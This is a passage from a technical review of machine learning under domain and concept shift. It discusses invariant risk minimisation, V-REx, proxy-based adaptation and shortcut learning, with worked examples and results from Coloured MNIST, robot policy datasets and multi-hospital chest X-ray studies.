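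Labelled examples in the context can help too, but a model may ignore them. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a transformer to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures whose backgrounds usually matched the bird. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, it did no better with 512 labelled examples than with two, because it had memorised the task. Scrambling the order of the image features in each training sequence made the model use its context. Training it on test cases where background and bird no longer matched made it rely less on the background, but this required background labels. The resulting model did well on the bird task but failed on other tasks with spurious features. Training on many different tasks helped, although the model remained brittle when the spurious feature was very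 strong.

The examples in the context also have to come from the right domain. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses systems that search a store of labelled examples and add those most similar to the current input to the context. If the store mixes domains with different P(Y|X), a bias remains however large the store grows, and a smaller store of well-matched examples can do better. The analysis treats the language model as a simple nearest-neighbour method, but experiments on sentiment classification agreed with it. In the shorts example, a search for similar people would return records from both towns, so the prediction would again be a blend of the two.

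### Adapting to a domain or using it as a shortcut

Real images contain a lot of information about where they came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three large web collections an image belonged to. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 45% for experts and 33% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that much of this success comes from image resolution. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. A model can therefore identify an image's collection without learning how the collections differ in subject matter.

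Such a trace can help or harm. Suppose each kiosk photographs its customers with its own camera, and each photograph carries a trace of its camera. A model that detects the trace can learn each town's correct rate. But if the owner moves the sunny town's camera to the grey town, the model will apply the sunny town's rate there and its prediction will be 29 points too high, a larger error than the pooled model's 20 points.

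The camera trace is also a shortcut to the label. A model that used only the trace would predict "will buy" in the sunny town and "won't buy" in the grey one, and would be right about 70% of the time. A model that used only clothing would be equally accurate, so nothing in ERM favours clothing over the trace. The same concern applies in medicine to X-ray models that recognise the hospital.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show how training produces this reliance. They studied the barely visible traces that cameras and JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files, leave in images. In the image collection ImageNet, they randomly assigned each class of object one of 22 compression settings, then varied the share of images in each class that had its assigned setting. The stronger the link, the more the trained network relied on compression. Its accuracy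 rose on test images with the same link and fell on the original test images. It also became better at detecting other traces, such as those of resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

The links also occur without anyone creating them. Among about 40 million web images with camera data, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They chose three sets of 6.4 million images each, with a strong, natural or weak link between subject and camera settings. Networks trained on the strong set were the most easily misled by camera traces and the worst at recognising content. This is good evidence that the mix of training data affects how a model uses a trace, because the size of the sets and the training method were the same.

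Removing the traces does little harm when the domain doesn't matter for the outcome. Stojnić and colleagues blurred some training images, altered their colours and turned some grey, which made a network less sensitive to both kinds of trace. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Their other remedy, an extra layer trained to hide compression traces, sometimes hurt models that were already not very sensitive. Sensitivity can also be useful, as the networks that relied most on compression were better at detecting AI-generated images. At the kiosks, hiding the camera trace would protect an owner who moves a camera, but it would bring back the pooled error for one who doesn't.

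Müller and colleagues tried to avoid this choice by switching between two models. They used coloured digits like those in Krueger and colleagues' example, but added a third domain in which the colour was badly misleading. One model used the colour and the other used only the shape. Based on a batch of images, a detector switched to the model that used colour in familiar domains and the shape-only model in new ones. Accuracy was 84% in the familiar domains and 73% in the new one, but fell to 14% in the new domain when the detector was given only one image at a time. The method needs a stable model to fall back on, which Müller and colleagues assumed they had. No such model exists for kiosks that record only clothing.

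## What domain labels and proxies can recover in theory

If every sales record includes the name of its town, a learner can compare the towns instead of averaging over them. Several training methods use such domain labels to find a relationship between inputs and outcome that is the same in every domain. Their guarantees usually require the records to include every cause of the outcome.

### Methods that search for an invariant predictor

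Invariant Causal Prediction (Peters et al., 2016) fits a linear model on each possible subset of the inputs and tests whether the model's errors look the same in every domain. It keeps only the inputs common to every subset that passes. The set of direct causes should pass if the process that turns them into the outcome is the same everywhere, because the errors will then be the same too. A subset that relies on a mere correlate should fail if the correlation changes in some domain.

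This search is of little use for photographs, because individual pixels have little meaning on their own. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, instead trains a network to summarise the input so that the same final classifier is the best possible one in every training domain. In practice, it adds a penalty whenever a small change to that classifier would lower the loss in some domain.

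The method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, called REx, compares only the domains' *risks*. A domain's risk is the model's average loss there. The main version, V-REx, minimises

(R₁ + … + R_m) + β × Var(R₁, …, R_m)

where R₁ to R_m are the risks in the m training domains and β is the weight on their variance. With β at zero, this is ordinary training with equal weight for each domain. A very large β forces the risks to be equal, even if the model has to do worse in the easier domains.

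In the coloured digits, for example, shape matches the class 75% of the time in both training domains, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If we take the error rate as the risk, a model that uses colour has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, and a model that uses shape has 0.25 in both. Colour has the lower total, so ERM selects it. But the variance of the risks is 0.0025 for colour and zero for shape, so V-REx selects shape once β exceeds 80.

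Minimising the worst risk among the training domains, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, would still favour colour, because the colour model's worst risk is 0.20, which is less than 0.25. Krueger and colleagues also consider weighted sums of the risks in which some weights are negative. For the colour model, eight times the first risk minus seven times the second is 0.90, which equals its error rate in a domain where colour matches the class only 10% of the time. They call the method extrapolation because no ordinary mixture of the training domains has so weak a match.

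### Why equal risks can expose a cause

Suppose that raising some input by 1 raises the outcome by 2, but a model has learned 1.5 and is right about everything else. In each of several domains, someone sets this input to a fixed value x. The model is then off by 0.5x, so its risk, the average squared error, is the variance of the noise plus 0.25x². If the noise has variance 1, setting the input to 1 or to −1 gives the same risk, 1.25, so comparing the risks in those two domains doesn't reveal the mistake. Adding a domain where someone sets the input to 2 does reveal it, because the risk there is 2.

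In general, the risk is a quadratic function of x, and a quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points. Theorem 1 in Krueger and colleagues' paper therefore requires three different interventions on every input. If a linear model has equal risks in all these domains, its weights are the true causal weights, which are zero for inputs that are not causes. The number of domains needed grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

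The theorem assumes that the inputs include all the causes of the outcome, that the domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the outcome is equally predictable for all values of the inputs. If some domains are noisier than others, equalising the risks makes the model predict badly in the less noisy domains, where it could do well. Krueger and colleagues found that IRM does better than REx in such cases.

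### What these methods do when a cause is hidden

The quadratic argument would still hold with a hidden cause whose distribution never changed, because that cause would add the same error in every domain. At the kiosks, the distribution does change and no function of clothing is invariant, so these methods have no invariant function to find.

V-REx still returns an answer for the two towns. With squared error and a very large β, it would predict 0.63 for a person in shorts and 0.30 for anyone else. ERM learns the same figures from a pool with 90% of its records from the grey town. Purchases are harder to predict in the grey town, so the risks become equal only if predictions for the sunny town get worse. In the sunny town, V-REx's prediction for people in shorts is 23 points too low, compared with 9 points for ERM on the equal pool.

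Invariant Causal Prediction is more likely to select no inputs. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, applied it to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with each of 730 days as a domain and four weather measurements as inputs. In all five test splits it selected no inputs, so it predicted the same average for every hour. Its squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares. The study shows that requiring invariance can make predictions worse when the records contain no invariant relationship, but it doesn't show that a hidden cause was responsible.

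### Why the labels have to come from outside the pool

Lin and colleagues' example of two different sets of domains with the same pooled table is one case of a general theorem. They prove that whenever a pool of data has some features with a stable link to the outcome and others without one, a different process could have produced exactly the same pool. In that process, at least one of the unstable features would be stable. A method that guesses the domains from inputs and outcomes alone therefore has to rely on some built-in preference.

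Their own method, ZIN, uses extra information such as the date or place of each example. It looks for the grouping of examples across which the relationships the model has learned vary most, and trains the model to be stable across those groups. They prove that this works in a fairly general setting under two conditions. The first is that the extra information adds nothing about the outcome once we know the stable features. The second is that, for every unstable feature, there is some grouping across which its link to the outcome changes.

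The quality of the extra information matters in practice. In one task, models had to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and smiling correlated with gender in the training data. With one extra annotation per picture and no gender labels, ZIN's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses, it was 67.3%. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

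At the kiosks, the town's name fails ZIN's first condition. Even if we know what someone is wearing, learning their town changes our estimate of how likely they are to buy, so ZIN's guarantee does not apply.

### How a proxy can correct predictions in a new town

More is possible if the records include both a domain label and a proxy. In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) assume latent shift, meaning that only the distribution of the hidden cause, P(Z), differs between domains. They show how to predict outcomes in a new domain without outcome records from it and without working out the hidden cause.

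The sunglasses can illustrate the method. As before, 90% of people wear them in the sun and 10% under cloud. Among people in shorts, this means that 85.3% wear sunglasses in the sunny town and 50% in the grey one. We now look for two scores, *a* for a person with sunglasses and *b* for a person without, whose average equals the purchase rate among people in shorts in each town:

0.853a + 0.147b = 0.862

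0.500a + 0.500b = 0.575

The solution is a = 0.98 and b = 0.17. These scores average 0.90 among people in the sun and 0.25 among people under cloud, which are the true purchase rates, so their average also matches the true rate for any mixture of sun and cloud. The scores are not themselves the purchase rates of people with and without sunglasses, and with a weaker proxy a score could even exceed 1. Tsai and colleagues call such a set of scores a "bridge function".

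In a new town, the owner only has to count sunglasses among people in shorts. If the town is sunny half the time, 74% of them wear sunglasses, and the scores give the correct prediction of 0.77. In the equally sunny town full of runners, the share is 59%, and the scores correctly give 0.65. The model trained on the equal pool predicts 0.77 in both towns. The scores work even for the runners, who dress differently, because the scores depend only on the link between weather and sunglasses and on the chance of a purchase given weather and clothing.

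When a hidden cause has a fixed number of values, the method of Tsai and colleagues needs at least that many training domains and at least that many proxy values. With two kinds of weather, it needs at least two towns. The towns must also differ in climate, because two equally sunny towns would give the same equation twice. So diverse domains help here, provided that the records show which town each observation came from and include a proxy.

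A hidden cause that varies continuously, such as temperature, is harder. For any finite number of training domains, Tsai and colleagues construct a case in which a wrong bridge function fits every training domain perfectly but fails in a new one. Its errors cancel out under each training domain's distribution of the hidden cause, but not under the new domain's. Tsai and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as domains are added if the relationships are smooth. In their simulations with a continuous hidden cause, the method adapted well after training on only two domains.

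The same scores can correct the advice to hand out shorts. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues prove that, with a proxy and sufficiently varied training domains, we can identify the causal effect of an input in a new domain where only the proxy is available. At the kiosks, we would weight the scores by the share of *all* passers-by who wear sunglasses, rather than the share among people in shorts. In the sunny town this share is 74%, which gives a purchase rate of 0.77 if everyone wears shorts. The calculation for other clothes also gives 0.77, so the owner would learn that free shorts have no effect on purchases.

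### Hidden values that training never covered

Another approach is to infer the hidden values themselves. Prashant and colleagues (2025) train a mixture of experts, in which each expert makes predictions for one value of the hidden cause. At the kiosks, one expert would learn the purchase rates in the sun and the other the rates under cloud. In a new domain, the method uses proxies to estimate how common each hidden value is and reweights the experts to match. Reddy and colleagues point out that this requires overlap, meaning that every hidden value in the new domain must also occur in training. The experts could handle a town with an unfamiliar share of sunny days, but not a town with snow, because snow did not occur in training.

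A proxy may also fail to distinguish hidden values that matter. Suppose the training towns have only hot sun, while the sun in a new town is mild. People there wear sunglasses as usual, but only half of those in the sun buy ice cream. If the town is sunny half the time, the scores still give people in shorts a 0.77 probability of buying ice cream, although the correct figure is 0.45. Neither the training records nor the new town's sunglasses would reveal the error.

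Rahiminasab and colleagues study such imperfect proxies. They group the hidden values that the proxy does not distinguish, such as hot sun and mild sun. They prove that the data can still determine a single predictor for the new domain if the training domains mix these groups in sufficiently different ways and a compatibility assumption holds. This assumption in effect requires that the differences relevant to the outcome lie between the groups, not within them. The mild-sun town violates it, and they acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption directly.

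Rahiminasab and colleagues' experiments suggest that imperfect proxies are a serious problem for earlier methods. On simulated data with a discrete proxy and the largest shift they tried, the squared error was 0.41 for Tsai and colleagues' method and 0.47 for Prashant and colleagues'. A simple model trained on a few labelled examples from the new domain had an error of 0.28, and Rahiminasab and colleagues' own method, which also uses some labelled examples from that domain, had an error of 0.22. They generated the hidden cause and the proxy themselves in all five datasets, so these results don't show how often real proxies are good enough.

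The latent-shift assumption also fails when the link between the hidden cause and the inputs changes, as it does in the runners' town. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for such cases in language models that needs only one training domain and no proxy. To justify it, they assume that a text's representation splits into a stable part, which drives the outcome, and parts that shift. They call this structure a "scaffold" and do not claim that language literally follows it. Working without labels and proxies therefore means relying more on assumptions.

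### When to keep an unstable input

An input can be worth using even if its link to the outcome is unstable. Zuo and Wang give a linear example in which we can calculate when this is so:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise

C1 is a hidden cause of the outcome Y, and C2 is a recorded cause. X is a proxy for C1 and has no effect on Y. C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

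Without X, the best prediction of Y is C2. This misses both C1 and the noise, so the average squared error is 2. With X, we can add X and C2 to get C1 plus noise, and half of this sum is the best estimate of C1. Using it lowers the error to 1.5. The table gives the errors of these two fixed predictors when conditions change:

| Conditions in the new domain | Error using C2 only | Error using C2 and X |
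|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| X has extra noise of variance 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| X has extra noise of variance 9 | 2.0 | 3.75 |
| C1 has extra variance of 9 | 11.0 | 3.75 |

When the mean of C1 rises, no subset of the inputs is invariant, but X becomes more useful because it picks up part of the change. A method that accepted only invariant inputs would discard X. X does harm only when something disturbs its link to C1, and in this example the extra noise must have a variance above 2. Zuo and Wang fit their predictors to a mixture of shifted domains, which changes the exact threshold but not the pattern.

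They therefore train a selector that takes the inputs in a new domain, without outcomes, and chooses which of them to use. Its training data must include some domains in which the proxy fails. The selector lowered the squared error on the bicycle data from 35.1 to 33.8, while a model that adjusted all its weights to each day's weather reached 30.4.

In the last two rows of the table, the variance of X rises from 3 to 12, and the joint distribution of C2 and X is the same in both rows. Yet X should be dropped in one case and kept in the other. No rule based only on the inputs can make the right choice in both, so choosing correctly requires some outcomes from the new domain or outside knowledge about what changed.

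### Do hidden confounders call for domain-specific relationships?

Reddy and colleagues argue more broadly that when a hidden confounder shifts, a model should learn a separate relationship for each domain instead of an invariant one. In their simulation of Simpson's paradox, a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped the wrong way, and IRM, V-REx and group distributionally robust optimisation made much the same mistake. A linear model recovered the correct, upward slope when it was also given summaries of each domain's inputs, such as their mean and spread. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved its predictions further.

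The summaries help because the confounder's average differs between domains and shifts the input's average with it. This result is good evidence that domain information can correct a pooled relationship, but input summaries may not be enough elsewhere, as the last two rows of the table show.

Reddy and colleagues also offer a general proof, Proposition 4.2, which relies on mutual information. I(A;B) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A;B|C) is the same quantity when we already know C. With E for the domain and Ŷ for the model's prediction, the proposition states that

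I(Y;Ŷ) = I(X;Y|E) − I(X;Y|Ŷ)

X can also stand for the model's internal summary of the inputs. The left side is the information the predictions carry about the outcome. The right side is the information the inputs carry within domains, minus the part the predictions don't capture. If this were correct, making predictions more informative would mean learning more about the relationships within domains.

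For the case where X causes Y, the proof assumes two inequalities:

I(X;E|Y) ≥ I(X;E)

I(Y;E|X) ≤ I(Y;E)

We can check the inequalities with the kiosk example, although the paper doesn't include this calculation. In the equal pool, clothing carries 0.096 bits about the town. Once we know whether the person bought ice cream, clothing adds only 0.042 bits, so the first inequality fails. Clothing has no effect on purchases in this example, but the inequality still fails if we give it a small one. If shorts lower the chance of a purchase in the sun from 0.90 to 0.85, the second figure rises only to 0.049, while the first stays at 0.096.

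Reddy and colleagues justify the first inequality by noting that knowing an outcome can create a link between its causes. For example, if someone buys ice cream despite wearing clothes that make a purchase less likely, the sun is probably out. This effect is real, but the sun also influences clothing directly. A purchase already reveals something about the weather, and so about the town, which leaves less for clothing to add. No condition in their Appendix A prevents this second effect from being larger.

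The two inequalities also conflict with each other. For any three variables, I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E) equals I(Y;E|X) − I(Y;E). The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero, and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both can hold only if it is zero. At the kiosks it is −0.054. The pooled model's predictions carry 0.116 bits of information about purchases, but the proposition's formula gives 0.062. The proof for the case where Y causes X has the same problem.

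The formula might still be roughly right for some real data. Reddy and colleagues report that the terms it leaves out often nearly cancel on their tabular datasets. However, their information estimates look unreliable, because they put concept shift at about 2 bits for yes-or-no outcomes such as diabetes, which can carry at most 1 bit.

Their practical advice does not depend on the proposition. At the kiosks, clothing and town together provide 0.177 bits of information about purchases, compared with 0.116 for clothing alone, and adding a variable can never reduce the amount of information. But the model benefits only in towns it can identify and has sales records from.

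## Experiments that change what goes into the training data

A model that is given only clothing can't predict correctly everywhere, whichever towns it is trained on, but pictures usually contain other useful information. The shape of a digit or a shadow on a lung means much the same thing wherever the picture comes from, so a model could rely on it and ignore the source. Whether ordinary training produces such a model depends on the mix of data, and researchers have tested this with coloured digits, robots and chest X-rays.

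### Coloured digits

The red and green digits that illustrated V-REx come from Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. A model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Shape agrees with the class 75% of the time in all three domains. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. On the training data, a model would therefore score 85% by colour alone and 75% by shape alone.

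*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives these accuracies:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Model trained on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained with ERM learned to rely mostly on colour. Its training accuracy was higher than colour alone allows, which suggests that it had also begun to memorise individual digits. Networks trained with V-REx and IRM scored within about six points of a model trained without colour.

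According to the caption of that table, some of the results came from tuning on the test set. This matters because the methods are very sensitive to their settings. Krueger and colleagues found that the weight on the penalty should go up after about 100 passes through the training data. Raising it too early pushes the network towards giving every digit the same answer. If it goes up too late, the network has already memorised the training digits, so its losses are close to zero in both domains and there is little left to equalise. They suggest raising the weight when memorising begins, which can be detected using only the training domains, but they found this rule by looking at runs on the same task.

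They also made three harder versions in which the training domains differed in how common certain classes, digits or shades were. For each degree of imbalance, they tried 340 random combinations of settings. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never beat guessing, and V-REx beat it with only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the combinations in the three versions. Someone without access to the test domain would have had trouble finding those combinations.

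*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for stricter comparisons. DomainBed uses each domain in turn as the test domain and tries 20 random settings per method. It usually chooses among those settings using only held-out examples from the training domains. On Coloured MNIST, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. Krueger and colleagues got 52.1% with V-REx under the same rules.

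These scores are not comparable with the 68.7% in the earlier table, because each is an average over three test domains. The separate results are more informative:

| Colour agrees with class in the test domain | ERM, usual rule | IRM, usual rule | ERM, tuned on test domain | IRM, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
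| 10% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

Only the last row matches the original experiment. In that row, tuning on the test domain raises IRM's accuracy by 55 points and ERM's by 20. IRM can therefore produce a model that uses shape, but the usual rule for choosing settings excludes it, because on held-out training examples a model that uses colour scores 85% and one that uses shape scores at most 75%. V-REx's average is so close to the other two that it probably failed in the same way.

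The first two rows amount to an experiment on diverse data, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not present them as one. In both, the training pool includes the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the class in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples. ERM then relies on shape and scores about 73%, close to the limit of 75%, without a penalty or domain labels. In this task, adding one suitable domain has the effect that supporters of diverse data hope for.

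The reversed domain can switch the most accurate guess from colour to shape even if it supplies less than half of the pool. If its share is *s*, colour agrees with the class in a fraction 0.85 − 0.75*s* of the examples. Once *s* is above about 0.13, this fraction is below 0.75 and the best guess follows shape. With a share of 10%, the best guess would still follow colour. Adding a hundred more domains in which colour agreed with the class 80% to 90% of the time would not help, because colour would predict the class better than shape in all of them.

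No method beat ERM's average accuracy across DomainBed's seven datasets by more than one point. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the datasets other than Coloured MNIST, the domain changes the pictures but probably not their correct labels. The near-tie on those datasets is therefore weak evidence about concept shift.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have not changed this picture much. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reran DomainBed under the usual rule. ERM scored 10.1% on the reversed domain, and three other methods scored between 10.0% and 10.6%. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) used a harder version, in which colour agreed with the label 95% of the time in training and 5% at test. ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored 5.0%. This is unsurprising for IRM and V-REx, which work by comparing domains, because there was only one training domain. The paper's own method reached 21.4%, or 69.1% when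 tuned on the test domain, so choosing the settings is still a large part of the problem.

Methods do better when they have more information about what can change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses a learned model of how the domains differ, which can recolour a red 5 as green. It averaged 68.5% over the three test domains, against 36.7% for ERM and 40.3% for IRM. Settings were chosen by holding out one training domain at a time, which is why ERM's average is lower than in DomainBed's usual comparison. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ in the new domain. It puts the worst-case risk under changes in colour at about 0.95 for ERM and 0.65 for IRM. Both approaches are consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem that pooled data alone cannot show which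 features are stable.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still treats Coloured MNIST as a standard task, but uses it for a different purpose, to test a method for estimating an upper limit on the error in a new domain.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the number of training domains under a fixed training budget. When they required a model's internal summary of the input to be invariant across all domains, accuracy in a new domain first rose and then fell as they added domains. They explain the fall with a theorem that the best invariant summary for ten domains can't be more informative than the best for any five of them, because a summary invariant across all ten is also invariant across the five. The fixed budget may also have contributed, because each domain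 gets a smaller share as domains are added. But their own method, which requires invariance only within groups of domains, held up better under the same budget. Adding domains can therefore hurt a method that requires too much invariance, even if it would help ERM.

### Merging robot data

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Developers train them on recordings from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of these recordings. Most covered fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of about 182,000 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset. The images also formed separate clusters, with little overlap between laboratories.

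Policies trained on this collection can ignore instructions. In a simulated scene, Xing and colleagues told three of them to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks came from different sub-datasets.

Merging datasets can cause this even if each laboratory collects its data carefully. Suppose that two laboratories have no instructions or camera viewpoints in common, and that each varies the viewpoint independently of the instruction. Within either laboratory's data, the viewpoint gives no information about the instruction. In the merged data, however, the viewpoint identifies the laboratory, which rules out all of the other laboratory's instructions.

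Xing and colleagues calculate its strength from entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely values have an entropy of 3 bits, and a single certain value has an entropy of 0. Let *u* be the instruction and *v* the viewpoint, with subscripts for the two laboratories. Uncertainty about the instruction in the merged data has two parts: 1 bit for which laboratory it came from, plus the average uncertainty within a laboratory. The same is true of the viewpoint:

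H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)] / 2

H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)] / 2

The viewpoint reveals the laboratory and nothing else about the instruction, so the mutual information I(u;v) is exactly 1 bit. To get a number between 0 and 1, they divide twice this information by the sum of the two entropies. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the laboratories, the result is

2 × 1 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

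If each laboratory has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each has eight equally common instructions and eight equally common viewpoints, C is 12 and the correlation is 0.25.

In the second case, the viewpoint still carries 1 bit of information about the instruction, but ignoring the instruction works less well. With one task per laboratory, a policy can always infer the task from the viewpoint. With eight, it can only guess among them, so training rewards it for reading the instruction. The formula can be misleading because variety in viewpoints and variety in instructions affect it equally. If each laboratory had eight viewpoints but only one instruction, C would be 6 and the correlation would fall to 0.4, but the viewpoint would still reveal the task every time.

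Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the correlation when the laboratories share some instructions or viewpoints. The bound is zero if they share all of them, but it is wrong if the laboratories use them in different proportions. Suppose both laboratories have the same two cameras and the same two tasks. The first uses the left camera 90% of the time and, independently, the first task 90% of the time. The second does the same with the right camera and the second task. In the merged data, 82% of recordings pair the first task with the left camera or the second task with the right one. The normalised correlation is 0.32, but the bound is 0. Overlap therefore removes the shortcut only if the laboratories also use the shared instructions and viewpoints in similar proportions.

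For a controlled test, they used LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with ten tasks. Each task was to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction varied. The training set had two halves, each with its own range of camera viewpoints and its own set of starting positions. At test, the researchers swapped the pairings, so a policy saw positions from one half through viewpoints from the other. They counted successes, and people watched the recordings and scored how clearly the robot did the task paired with that viewpoint in training.

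The experiment tested Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions, and MiniVLA and π0, which do. π0 had already been trained on large robot datasets. When viewpoints varied little within each half of the data and were far apart between the halves, all three policies failed every swapped test. Widening the range of viewpoints in each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut and led to some successes. The policies stopped relying on the shortcut before they became good at the tasks. More starting positions also helped the two policies that take instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

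These results support the general idea more than the exact formula. Xing and colleagues widened the viewpoint ranges but kept their centres fixed, which also brought the edges of the ranges closer together. They also deliberately chose ranges near the point where behaviour changed, so the experiments don't show how much variety a real collection would need.

In one of their tests, they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so each viewpoint identified one task. MiniVLA's success rate on the swapped tests fell to zero. Extra variety helped only when viewpoints and tasks varied independently of each other.

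They found the same effect with a real robot arm. They trained π0 further on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras and tried two remedies:

| Further training data | Shortcut score (0 to 1) | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 0.6 | 20% |
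| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

π0's earlier training on large robot datasets did not prevent it from learning a shortcut from 40 demonstrations. The third object removed the shortcut even though the tissue bag still appeared only on the left and the snack bag only on the right. If the new object supplied half of the demonstrations, the normalised correlation between camera and instruction would fall from 1 to 0.4, and a policy could no longer infer the task from the camera alone. The third object also added more data, which may account for part of the gain. There were only ten trials per condition, but the improvement is large. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection, or tested their remedies at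 that scale.

### Adding a second hospital

Hospitals share most illnesses and types of machine with other hospitals, but they differ in how common each illness is and in the marks their equipment leaves on images. An early study by Zech and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, showed that a network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from. According to Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, Zech and colleagues also found that training on two sources gave better average accuracy on a test set drawn from both than training on either alone.

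Compton and colleagues asked what happens to the patients for whom the model does worst. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with between 100,000 and 243,000 images each, and nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label they trained a network on one hospital's images, then trained another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. With four choices of first hospital, three of second hospital and nine labels, they made 108 comparisons.

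They measured worst-group accuracy across four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered it in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This was a favourable test for adding data, because the new images came from a hospital that was also in the test set. When they cut the combined set to the size of the original, the share rose to 51%, so some of the second hospital's benefit had come from having more images.

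An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 30% of patients at hospital A are ill and 5% at hospital B, and that at both hospitals a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A model trained only on A assigns a patient with a shadow a 0.77 chance of being ill. If it labels patients as ill whenever that chance is above one half, it correctly classifies 80% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones at both hospitals.

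The training data now also includes an equal number of images from B. If the model can't tell which source an image came from, a shadow means a 0.63 chance of illness in the combined data, and the model's predictions stay the same. If it can tell, it learns that a shadow means a 0.77 chance at A but only 0.30 at B, so it classifies every patient at B as healthy. Average accuracy at B rises from 89.5% to 95%, but accuracy for B's ill patients falls from 80% to zero.

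Real X-rays do contain information about their source. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise a disease also represented the hospital, and a simple classifier could identify the hospital from those representations almost perfectly, even for hospitals that were not in the training data. The same kind of classifier recognised the disease only 70% to 80% of the time. A network trained to recognise hospitals could distinguish two of the four X-ray collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy, using a patch of 8 × 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

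They also looked for signs that the networks used this information. A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should be more accurate for ill patients at hospitals where the disease is common and for healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and less accurate for everyone else. Of the 47 comparisons with lower worst-group accuracy, 37 had this pattern.

Another possible cause is that the second hospital makes illness rarer in the pool. In the invented example, if B supplied four fifths of the images and the images did not reveal their source, a shadow would mean only a 0.47 chance of illness. The model would then classify everyone at both hospitals as healthy. But this would harm ill patients at A, whom a hospital shortcut should help, so it doesn't explain the pattern in those 37 comparisons well. It may have contributed to the other ten.

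A common remedy for such shortcuts is to balance the data. Compton and colleagues removed healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer until both hospitals had the same disease rate. In the invented example, a shadow would then mean a 0.77 chance of illness at both hospitals, and worst-group accuracy would return to 80%. In practice, balancing improved 45 of the 47 cases harmed by adding a second hospital's data, but in 14 of the 47, training on both hospitals was still worse than training on one.

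Balancing can also do harm. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital had not lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because it discarded data. Across all the tasks, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of cases, or in 16% when the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed. Even when balancing helps, that doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the harm, because removing healthy patients also makes illness more common in the pool, which would correct the other problem too.

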